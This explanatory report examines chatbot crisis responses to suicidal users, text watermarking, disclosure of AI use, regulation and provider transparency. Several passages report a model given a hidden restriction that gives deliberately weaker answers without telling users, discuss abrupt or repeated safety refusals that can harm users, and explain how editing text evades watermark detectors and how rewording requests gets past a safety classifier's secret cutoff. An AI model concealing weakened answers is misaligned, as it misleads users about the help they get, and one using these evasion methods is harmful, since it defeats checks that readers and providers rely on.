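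Not wanting to be a burden was also the most common answer when participants picked their single most important reason, though only 18% picked it. Overall, 49% chose a reason involving other people, and 19% chose cost or waiting times. This comparison is a little unfair because the survey offered four reasons involving other people and only two involving cost or waiting times.

These reasons help explain why a crisis number can fail to address a person's problem. One participant feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A hotline doesn't solve that problem, and calling one might make admission more likely.

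### Who wants escalation

Survey participants ranked six chatbot replies to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act. In three of them, the chatbot escalates by showing crisis resources at once, acknowledging the user and then showing them, or immediately connecting the user to a human. In the other three, it puts conversation first by asking a few safety questions before suggesting tailored help, asking what kind of help the user wants, or continuing to talk and giving resources only if the user asks or the danger becomes clear.

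Varadarajan and colleagues turned each ranking into a score:

*E* = *C* − *R*

- *C* is the average rank of the three conversational replies, where 1 is the best rank and 6 the worst.
- *R* is the average rank of the three escalating replies.
- *E* can run from −3 to +3, and a positive score favours escalation.

Preference for escalation fell as clinical severity rose. The average score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The last score is close to indifference, so even the group at highest risk did not reject escalation on average. The last two groups presumably overlap, since someone with suicidal thoughts can have other markers of risk.

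The score also combines replies that people may feel very differently about. Across the whole sample, the most popular reply acknowledged the user and then showed crisis resources. People disagreed about immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The averages don't show whether the people at highest risk were less favourable to crisis numbers, to human connection or to both.

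Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as most important in emotional support from AI (4.46 out of 5), followed by openness about the limits of privacy (4.34), practical guidance (4.31), respectful pushback (4.21) and noticing a crisis (4.16). Warmth came last at 3.99, but most people still considered it very important. Only about a third wanted the AI to act like a therapist.

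Of the 15 chatbot behaviours in the survey, participants approved most strongly of suggesting professional or crisis support, which 89% had experienced. However, people who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Those suggestions may work better, or chatbots may make them more often to people who have already mentioned a friend.

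### When the user declines help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how long chatbots keep recommending outside help to someone who doesn't want it. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each conversation, the simulated user opened with a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or a stated intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

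Every chatbot initially recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal (it persisted through an average of 0.01 refusals), while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always persisted through all ten (an average of 9.94). The table lists some of the models in order of persistence.

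| Model | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety while the user was refusing | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% of conversations | 2% of replies | 99% of conversations |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
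| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

A chatbot can score low on persistence and still respond to the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply while the user was refusing help, and usually came back to the recommendation later. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

In all five model lines the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version gave up sooner. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's models, by about half. This brings the models closer to what the survey's higher-risk participants preferred, but nobody has shown that companies made the change for that reason, or that it is good for users. The less persistent chatbots were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered the first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."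 Someone who already avoids burdening other people could easily take that as permission to rely on the chatbot alone.

Persistence depended more on which chatbot was used than on how severe the opening message was. Opening messages that stated an intention to act led to an average of only 1.26 more refusals than those that expressed a wish to be dead. Of the 8,818 replies in which a chatbot urged the user to seek help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping them.

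Nepal and colleagues used a simulated user who never explained a refusal and never softened. They also reached the models through developer APIs, without the extra instructions and safety layers a consumer app may add. A real person using ChatGPT or Claude might therefore have quite a different experience.

### The case against abrupt refusal

Some critics think a chatbot's safety response can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Their main evidence is *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), a study based on interviews in early 2024 with 19 people about using chatbots for their mental health. Most described good experiences, but a majority said that scripted warnings or advice to see a professional had interrupted the chatbot's support. Li, an 18-year-old in Britain, felt that "you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech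 Republic, told a chatbot that her local crisis line had not helped, but it kept telling her to speak to a professional.

After a chatbot flagged a message from A.D., a 25-year-old American interviewee, he started avoiding the subjects he thought had caused the flag, because the experience "almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". The theory of chilling effects predicts this kind of avoidance. A provider that looked only at his later chats might wrongly conclude that he was feeling better.

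Interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* show how a safety response can make the chatbot seem like an opponent. One man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. Another interviewee disliked referrals to the American crisis line 988 because a call might lead to a police welfare check.

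Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, named this problem "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They start from attachment theory, which explains how people form bonds and react to losing them. A user who confides in a chatbot may come to feel safe with it, much as a patient does with a therapist. Therapists consider ending therapy suddenly, without preparing the patient, to be abandonment, because it can cause distress and mistrust. Ni and Yang argue that a sudden refusal could do similar damage when the user most needs support, and discourage them from seeking help from anyone.

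One proposal is for a chatbot to explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, say plainly that a safety rule applies, and offer a choice of next steps. These might include a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person, or a plan for calling a helpline. The chatbot would also ask what might make reaching out easier, which the chatbots in the 2026 test hardly ever did.

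The paper is conceptual and measures no outcomes. Besides theory, it relies mainly on Siddals and colleagues and on one anonymous post from the Chinese social network RedNote. Siddals and colleagues interviewed volunteers, mostly with milder conditions, so their study shows that safety responses can feel like rejection but doesn't show that they lead to self-harm. Chatbots have also changed since early 2024. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to a user who was refusing help.

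Removing refusals may not make replies safer either. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and had another model check the replies for problems such as ignoring the distress or giving inaccurate information. When the researchers told the models what a post was about, refusals generally fell, but the replies did not reliably improve. The share of GPT-4o-mini's replies with at least one problem rose from 39% to 57% on Reddit posts. Instructions that clinicians had helped write worked much better. They reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. The study can't show whether the instructions would help people in distress, because no one in distress read the replies.

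### The clinical reply

Clinicians can answer that a preference against escalation doesn't show that escalation does harm. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If so, their reluctance is partly a feature of the illness, and a chatbot that simply deferred to it would give the least help to the people in most danger.

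The participants whose preference for escalation was weaker also reported more trouble with AI. Those with suicidal thoughts in the past year found it about as helpful as others did, but they relied on it more and had more harmful experiences. Participants reported whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these had happened to 44% of participants without active thoughts of killing themselves, 67% of those with such thoughts, and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year.

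This is a good reason not to leave people in crisis alone with a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence for any particular form of escalation. Participants were recalling a year of conversations, and those in greater distress may have prompted worse replies or been more likely to remember them. The survey also doesn't show that a crisis number would have prevented the harm.

People can also change their minds about an unwelcome intervention. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, one user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. A clinician in the same study described patients who threatened to stop confiding in her after she had to report that they were suicidal. She could try to rebuild their trust, but she doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

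### The study that would settle it

A Dutch trial by Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, is the closest existing model for a decisive study. The researchers recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but said they were not very likely to contact it. They asked all the participants what was holding them back, and the most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. They then randomly assigned half to receive a message tailored to their answer and the rest to receive standard advice.

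The tailored message did not increase immediate contact. Among people who finished, 33% of those who got the tailored message used a link to the helpline, compared with 36% of those who got the standard advice. The tailored group said they were more likely to make contact later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did. Because both groups answered the question about barriers, the trial can't show whether asking it helps.

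A chatbot trial could give every suicidal user a crisis number at first, as all 17 chatbots already do, and vary only what happens if the user declines. With one group, the chatbot would keep repeating its recommendation. With a second, it would stop but keep asking about safety. With a third, it would ask what makes seeking help difficult and try to solve that problem. Researchers would then follow everyone for at least six months and compare suicide attempts, contact with professionals or friends, and whether people still told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

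The trial would have to be large, because even in this group most people don't attempt suicide in any given six months. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who attempt suicide in the two groups being compared.
- 7.84 is the value that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

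If 2% of one group and 1.5% of another attempted suicide (invented rates), a study would need about 10,800 people in each group to detect the difference. Few hospitals could recruit that many, but OpenAI could approach a small fraction of the million or so users a week in its own estimate.

No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that abruptly cuts them off. A provider could instead test that part of Ni and Yang's argument by applying Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered prompts to its existing records.

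Keeping track of participants would be harder than finding them. More than a third of the people in the Dutch trial closed the page before the end, although the researchers had designed the trial to take less than ten minutes. A six-month trial would probably lose more, and those who stopped answering might be the people who had stopped confiding in anyone. Researchers would therefore need participants' consent at the start to check their hospital and death records.

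## Watermarks and the hiding of AI use

People who hide things from a chatbot may also hide their use of it from other people. A student might not want a teacher to know that ChatGPT wrote an essay, and an employee might not want a manager to know that it drafted a report. A text watermark can reveal this use. It mainly serves teachers, editors and other readers, so users are largely right when they say it isn't meant to benefit them.

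### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one partly at random. A watermark uses that randomness to leave a pattern in the text.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that repeats four steps for each new token:

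1. A secret rule turns the previous token into a number.
2. The number sets a random number generator, which splits the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
4. It picks the next token as usual, so green tokens come up more often.

The lists change with every token, so no word is always green. When only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the extra score for green words rarely changes which word the model picks.

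A detector needs the secret rule but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and works out how surprising the count would be if the writer knew nothing about the rule:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

- *G* is the number of green tokens in the text.
- *T* is the total number of tokens.
- *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones by chance. If the detector finds 130, *z* is 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag any text that scores above 4, which human writing should do only about three times in 100,000. (Text that repeats the same phrase many times can score too high, unless the detector counts the phrase only once.)

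Watermarked 200-token passages from a small model contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. The table applies those results to texts that mix model and human writing, assuming that 80% of the model's tokens and 50% of the person's are green.

| Text | Expected green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all by a person | 100 | 0 |
| 200 tokens, all by the model | 160 | 8.5 |
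| 200 tokens, half by each | 130 | 4.2 |
| 200 tokens by the model, after a person replaces every fourth one | 130 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 tokens by a person, of which the model changes 10% | 530 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 tokens by a person, of which the model changes 10% | 2,650 | 4.2 |

(Replacing a token also changes the lists for the next one, which is why editing a quarter of the text spoils about half the pattern.)

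A count of 130 could therefore come from a student who wrote half the passage or from one who wrote none of it but swapped some words. The last row is more worrying for honest users, because light corrections that go undetected in a short essay can add up to a positive result in a thesis chapter.

### What the mark reveals about the user

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, and contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* calls this kind of mark "zero-bit", because it reveals only whether a text is marked.

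A provider could use a watermark to identify users by giving each one a separate key and testing a text against every key. Testing more keys produces more accidental matches. With a million users, about 30 keys would match a text by chance at a threshold of 4. To keep the risk of any accidental match below 1%, the provider would need a threshold of about 5.6, or 140 green tokens out of 200. The small model's passages averaged well above that, so a few hundred words could be enough to trace a user.

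A provider that stores conversations doesn't need such a watermark, since it could search its records for the text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, mention such searches as an alternative to watermarking and warn that they raise privacy concerns. Someone who fears being identified has more reason to worry about logging than about the watermark.

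Ordinary users can't check what a watermark contains, so they have to trust the provider's description of it. Even a specialist has trouble confirming that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the one Anthropic says is in Claude Fable 5.1's text, without having Anthropic's key. A published test found nothing in any of ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern that was absent from two Claude models not yet listed as marked. The result still counted as inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions more than others. By 8 November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, and one of them had developed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

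### Whether the text gets worse

Some users object to the mark even in conversations nobody else will read. The blogger John Gruber made this objection most angrily, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Anthropic first announced the watermark without explaining how it worked, and Gruber assumed it would use invisible characters. When he learned that it affected word choice, he complained that Anthropic was making Claude's writing worse "for purposes that do not benefit me in any way". He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a system that sometimes favours the second-best word must by definition harm the text.

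That argument holds against the green-list scheme, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. It is weaker against Claude's watermark, a version of Google's SynthID-Text. In the simplest form of that method, the software draws two candidates for the next word using the model's own probabilities, and a secret rule gives each a score of 0 or 1. The software then picks the candidate with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie.

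Suppose the model gives "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%. Two draws will both be "grey" 36% of the time and will differ 48% of the time. Over many sentences the rule favours each word equally often, so "grey" wins half of the mixed draws, and its total is 36% + 24% = 60%, the same as before. The full method runs a knockout tournament with many more candidates (30 rounds in most of Google's experiments) and also leaves each word's overall chance unchanged.

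An unmarked Claude would also pick "overcast" some of the time, by chance. The secret rule replaces that random choice, and Gruber never had a model that always chose the best word. He does have a point about individual sentences, because the chance of "grey" rises to 84% where the rule happens to favour it. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that their method makes a model's replies to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

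Google tested the watermark's effect on real users of its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a version with the watermark and an equal number to a version without it, then compared the ratings on about 20 million replies. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Gruber calls the evidence from thumbs ratings worthless, since nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple". The ratings are certainly a crude measure of prose, but Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and found no significant difference in helpfulness, coherence or overall quality. Those answers came from a small model explaining things in simple terms, so readers who pay close attention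 to wording might still notice a difference, though most evidently don't.

### A mark users know about

OpenAI had a more commercial worry. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built a text watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. According to The Decoder (2024), the watermark had been ready for about a year. In an April 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival didn't. According to the Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024), another survey that month found that people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one.

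The survey of ChatGPT users and the Gemini test can easily both be right. OpenAI asked people how they would react to a watermark they knew about, while Google measured how users rated watermarked replies. Those users presumably didn't know about the watermark, since Google ran the test before bringing it into Gemini. A user may find a watermarked essay just as good as an unmarked one and still not want to hand it in.

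The test wouldn't have measured the objections of Gemini's users even if they had been told about it. Both groups would have been told the same thing, so any resentment would have affected both groups' ratings. Users who switched to another chatbot wouldn't have given a rating.

The 30% is probably too high as a forecast. It is easy to say in a survey that you would use a product less, and people had been reminded in the question that they could go to a rival. OpenAI's fear was still reasonable, because a company that is alone in marking its text, like one that refuses more than its rivals do, loses users while mostly benefiting other people. That also helps explain the four-to-one majority, since people can want a mark on the text they read even if they don't want one on the text they send.

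### The price of admitting AI use

Users have a good practical reason to hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that that person used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

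In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, the two researchers found that the penalty persisted when they reworded the admission, when people already knew about the AI use, and whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate imposed a smaller penalty. The fall in trust came largely from a feeling that using AI for the task wasn't legitimate, so the penalty may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of more jobs.

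EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* notes that many workers are understandably cautious about mentioning their AI use. A watermark could reveal it for them, and Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that being exposed by someone else reduces trust even more than disclosing it oneself.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) tested notices about AI use on news articles and found that a long explanation reduced trust, while a single line did not. But news readers have less reason than teachers or clients to care who did the work, so even a brief notice might reduce a teacher's trust in a student or a client's trust in a designer.

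### False accusations

Honest people also have reason to fear detection. In 2023 an instructor at a Texas university withheld students' grades after asking ChatGPT whether it had written their essays. ChatGPT answered yes, though it had no way to check. Commercial detectors are more reliable, but they look for typical features of AI prose, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that these detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often than other people's.

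A watermark should treat those writers more fairly, because the detector looks for a secret pattern and ignores style. Someone who writes every word without AI will rarely match it, though how rarely depends on where the provider sets the threshold. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when it is set to flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. That false-positive rate is far higher than the one Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated for their threshold, and the detection rate is lower. This may be partly because more advanced models tend to give one next word most of the probability, which leaves less room to embed the pattern by changing word choices.

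Editing AI text makes the detector's results less fair. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short passages, 100 of them from ChatGPT. At the detection rates OpenAI reports, if the cheats change nothing, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 honest students, so 10% of those flagged are innocent. If the cheats all change a quarter of the words, it flags only 17 of them but the same 9 honest students, so 35% of those flagged are innocent. Results would be better for longer essays. Still, the example supports a complaint by the developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, that the mark concentrates suspicion on ordinary users and works worst against deliberate deception.

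An accurate mark can also lead to a false accusation. Someone who writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it will get a fully marked text, because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could have the same problem after using Claude to tidy its own press release. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too little of a mark to detect. This is true of a short text, but a user can't easily tell in advance how much editing will leave a detectable mark.

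A student accused of using AI can't prove their innocence by showing that an essay lacks Claude's watermark, since they could have used another model or edited the watermark away.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Models already on the market have a transition period. Separately, whoever publishes the material must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, such text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

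These exceptions produce odd results. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a news site can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, while Claude's watermark can end up in an email Claude only proofread, which the Act doesn't require anyone to mark.

The European Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 on how companies can comply, and about 190 organisations have signed it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must give users and researchers a way to detect their marks, usually for free. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* adds that providers' terms must forbid users from removing the watermark. Gruber observes that, taken literally, this would forbid users from rephrasing what a chatbot wrote, because the watermark consists of the choice of words.

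California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover text, so Claude's text watermark reaches American users because of EU rules and Anthropic's decision to apply it everywhere.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no reliable way yet to limit the mark to one region. Google announced text watermarking in Gemini in May 2024, long before the duty applied. OpenAI was the last of the three to act, and its watermark is more limited. It announced textGrain for ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that the watermark will at first apply only to users in the EU. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026)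 reports that businesses that build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on. For images, Anthropic attaches signed information to the file, and OpenAI does the same and adds a SynthID watermark.

Americans now have a choice close to the one in the 2023 survey, between Claude, which marks its text, and ChatGPT, which by default doesn't. In August, TechRadar's *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers* quoted a prediction that users would leave Claude. If users care about marking as much as the survey suggests, Claude should have lost more ground to ChatGPT in the United States than in the EU after both Anthropic and OpenAI were marking text in the EU. Both companies have released new models since August, which would also affect market share, but those releases should matter in both regions.

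### More candid or more secretive

Whether a watermark makes people admit to using AI depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Hiding it costs less trust, on average, than admitting it when

*q* × *e* < *d*

- *q* is the chance that someone finds out.
- *e* is the trust lost if they do.
- *d* is the trust lost by admitting it at the start.

If being caught hiding AI use loses someone twice as much trust as admitting it (an invented ratio), hiding it loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. With an employer who runs OpenAI's detector on every short document, an employee who pastes in ChatGPT's text unchanged has about an 80% chance of being caught and would keep more trust by admitting it. One who first changes a quarter of the words has a 17% chance and would keep more by saying nothing. The watermark could therefore make people more open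 about using AI if they paste text unchanged, but more secretive if they edit it first.

People don't always act on such calculations. The experiments on disclosure measured how others react to an admission, not whether the threat of detection leads more people to admit using AI. A university could test this by telling a random half of its courses that it will check essays for watermarks, then asking every student to declare any AI use. It would also have to look for signs of paraphrasing, because a fall in detected watermarks could mean either that students had stopped using AI or that they had learned to disguise it.

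The detector's effects depend on who can use it. OpenAI is starting with researchers, so for now neither suspicious employers nor the people they might accuse have access. If anyone could use the detector, a student who had asked ChatGPT only to correct the grammar could check an essay before handing it in, but a student who had asked ChatGPT to write the whole essay could keep changing words until the watermark disappeared.

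## What users should be told

John Gruber's wrong guess about Claude's watermark showed that telling users a safety feature exists is not enough. They also need to know what broadly triggers it, whether it has just acted, who can see the conversation, and how to contest the result.

A provider can answer some of these questions well and others badly. OpenAI announced safety routing in advance, but understated what triggered it and gave users no reliable way to tell which replies it affected. Anthropic disclosed the limits on Claude Fable 5 in the model's system card, but an AI researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it.

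The table suggests what a provider could reasonably tell users about each feature.

| Feature | That it exists | What triggers it | Whether it has acted | Who can see the chat | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Published rules | Kinds of request | A plain statement in the reply | The same people as any other chat | Add context or report a mistake |
| Routing | A page in the settings | Kinds of subject | A label on the reply | The same people, unless the switch prompts a review | Switch back or report a mistake |
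| Monitoring | A notice in the chat window | Kinds of danger | A message after a person has read the chat | Software, named groups of staff and, rarely, the police | Appeal against any penalty |
| Logging | A notice in the chat window | Normal storage, safety flags and court orders | A warning on deletion if a copy will remain | Staff, contractors and courts | Delete the chat or dispute the flag |
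| Watermark | A help page | Which products and regions it covers | A detector that users can try | Nobody, if the mark contains no user data | Show drafts to whoever makes the accusation |

A provider can easily give some of these answers. For example, it can label a rerouted reply without revealing how the router works. Telling someone that a reviewer has read their chat is harder, because the reviewer may have found something dangerous.

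### What providers promise

Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should, by default, be willing to tell users what it can't help with, whatever an operator instructs, so that they can look elsewhere. It should never "sandbag", meaning deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. They want Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" that is open about declining, even if it doesn't give its reasons.

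They also distinguish between a business that limits what Claude does and one that turns Claude against the people using it. An airline may tell its chatbot not to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers would take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The airline must not use the chatbot to deceive customers in ways that damage their interests, or to keep them from getting help they urgently need.

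These rules govern the model and the businesses that build on it, but don't clearly cover what Anthropic's engineers add around the model. Five months after the date on the constitution, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden restriction that looks very much like sandbagging.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promised to be transparent with ChatGPT's users about the important rules and the reasons for them. It also promised to disclose more when it changed a model's behaviour in significant ways, for instance through hidden instructions or because of local law. It encouraged, but did not require, other companies that use its models to follow these principles.

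OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five core values, a change it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the new structure probably isn't a retreat from openness.

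OpenAI's Model Spec leaves out most of the features that make users feel watched. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that fairness requires letting users find out why an AI treats them as it does. But it also explains that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and excludes monitoring and policy enforcement. A user whose account OpenAI has closed can learn from the Spec how ChatGPT should refuse a request, but not why the account was closed.

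OpenAI writes in its usage policies that it assumes "the very best of our users", and promises privacy safeguards, clear review processes and a right to appeal. The policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI may have meant this for people who hunt for jailbreaks, but read literally, it might also cover a user like lex-au, who sent test prompts to find out when ChatGPT was switching models. Users have less reason to believe a provider's notices if nobody outside the company is allowed to check them.

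Notices about routing, review and storage should come from the software that handles those steps, and appear outside the model's reply. Asking the model is not a good substitute, because a model trained to be honest can still be wrong about the system around it, as ChatGPT was when it told Allan Brooks that it would escalate his conversation.

Good records of ordinary changes would also help, because users could then rule out safety features as the cause of a bad answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 the company reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some questions and accidentally reduced thinking time for the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting on 4 February. Subscribers who believed the model was thinking less during those weeks were right, but no safety feature was involved.

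### What the chat window leaves out

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) compared the February 2026 policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in its interface, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. All five also trained their models on consumer chats by default.

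Some of the details would surprise even a careful user. On at least two services, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user had opted out. On another, agreeing to training extended chat storage from 30 days to five years, although users could delete chats earlier. Companies could keep reviewed chats for up to three years after users deleted them.

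Storing chats and training on them affect how users see safety features, because a user who learns that staff may read chats can't tell whether they are trying to prevent a murder or improve a product. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users, and by default it could use past chats to choose the ads if the user had memory switched on. Christakis recommends separate descriptions and controls for safety, analytics and training. That would at least let a user accept monitoring for violence without also accepting analytics or training.

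The study covers what companies disclose, so it can't show how many conversations people read or whether staff follow the rules. Christakis also doubts that warnings are enough. If a company tells users not to share sensitive information but designs a product that encourages them to, it leaves them to deal with a risk it created.

### Reasons for secrecy

Providers have good reasons to withhold some details. If OpenAI announced that it reported threats only when the user named a target, a weapon and a date, a careful attacker would leave out the date. Explaining a refusal can also reveal dangerous information. If someone asks whether a list of chemicals would make a nerve agent, an explanation that identifies the chemical behind the refusal would tell them which one matters.

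A secret cutoff protects less when users can see whether a request was blocked. Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score above a secret cutoff, which could be any of 128 scores, and an attacker can make a request milder or more explicit in small steps. The attacker would find the cutoff in seven attempts by always testing the middle of the remaining range, because 2⁷ = 128. Real attackers have much less control over the score, but they can still reword a request until it is no longer blocked. Extra checks on accounts that keep triggering the classifier probably help more than hiding the cutoff.

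The threshold for a police referral is much harder to discover by experiment, because the user sees nothing until officers arrive. Publishing it would give an attacker information that is hard to get any other way.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding the Fable 5 restriction. But hiding it also meant honest users could have relied on a weaker answer without knowing it was weaker.

### Could the provider defend it in public?

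In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. By this standard, a chatbot's safety feature is acceptable only if the provider could openly defend it to the people it affects.

Safety rules also affect people who aren't users. OpenAI's rule for police referrals affects the person it reports, the people that person might shoot, and someone who was only joking and gets a police visit by mistake. A would-be killer will object to any rule that works, so we can't judge a rule by whether everyone agrees to it. It is more useful to ask what rule people would accept if they didn't know which of these positions they would end up in.

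Users can accept a safety feature even if its exact thresholds are secret. Drivers can accept unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are, because they know that the police use them, what the police are looking for and how to contest a fine. Similarly, ChatGPT users can accept that OpenAI won't publish exactly how it assesses threats, as long as the company tells them that it does assess threats and sometimes calls the police.

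A secret measure is much harder to defend. If Anthropic asked its customers in advance to accept that it would sometimes give them deliberately worse answers and never tell them when, some might agree for questions about nerve agents, since a false answer could waste a terrorist's time in a way that a refusal wouldn't. But a false answer could also injure an honest chemist who followed it. For questions about AI research, the angry reaction to Fable 5 suggests that many would refuse.

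The principle is weak if a company only imagines defending its decisions, because people who do this usually find their own defence convincing. Anthropic presumably thought it had good reasons in June. Publishing a measure tests those reasons properly because the people affected can challenge them. Where a threshold has to stay secret, an outside auditor could compare it with the public description and report whether they match.

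### Whether an explanation restores trust

Some of the best field evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts and only sometimes explain why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts. Explanations were associated with lower odds of a user having another post removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for a company that can't write to each user individually.

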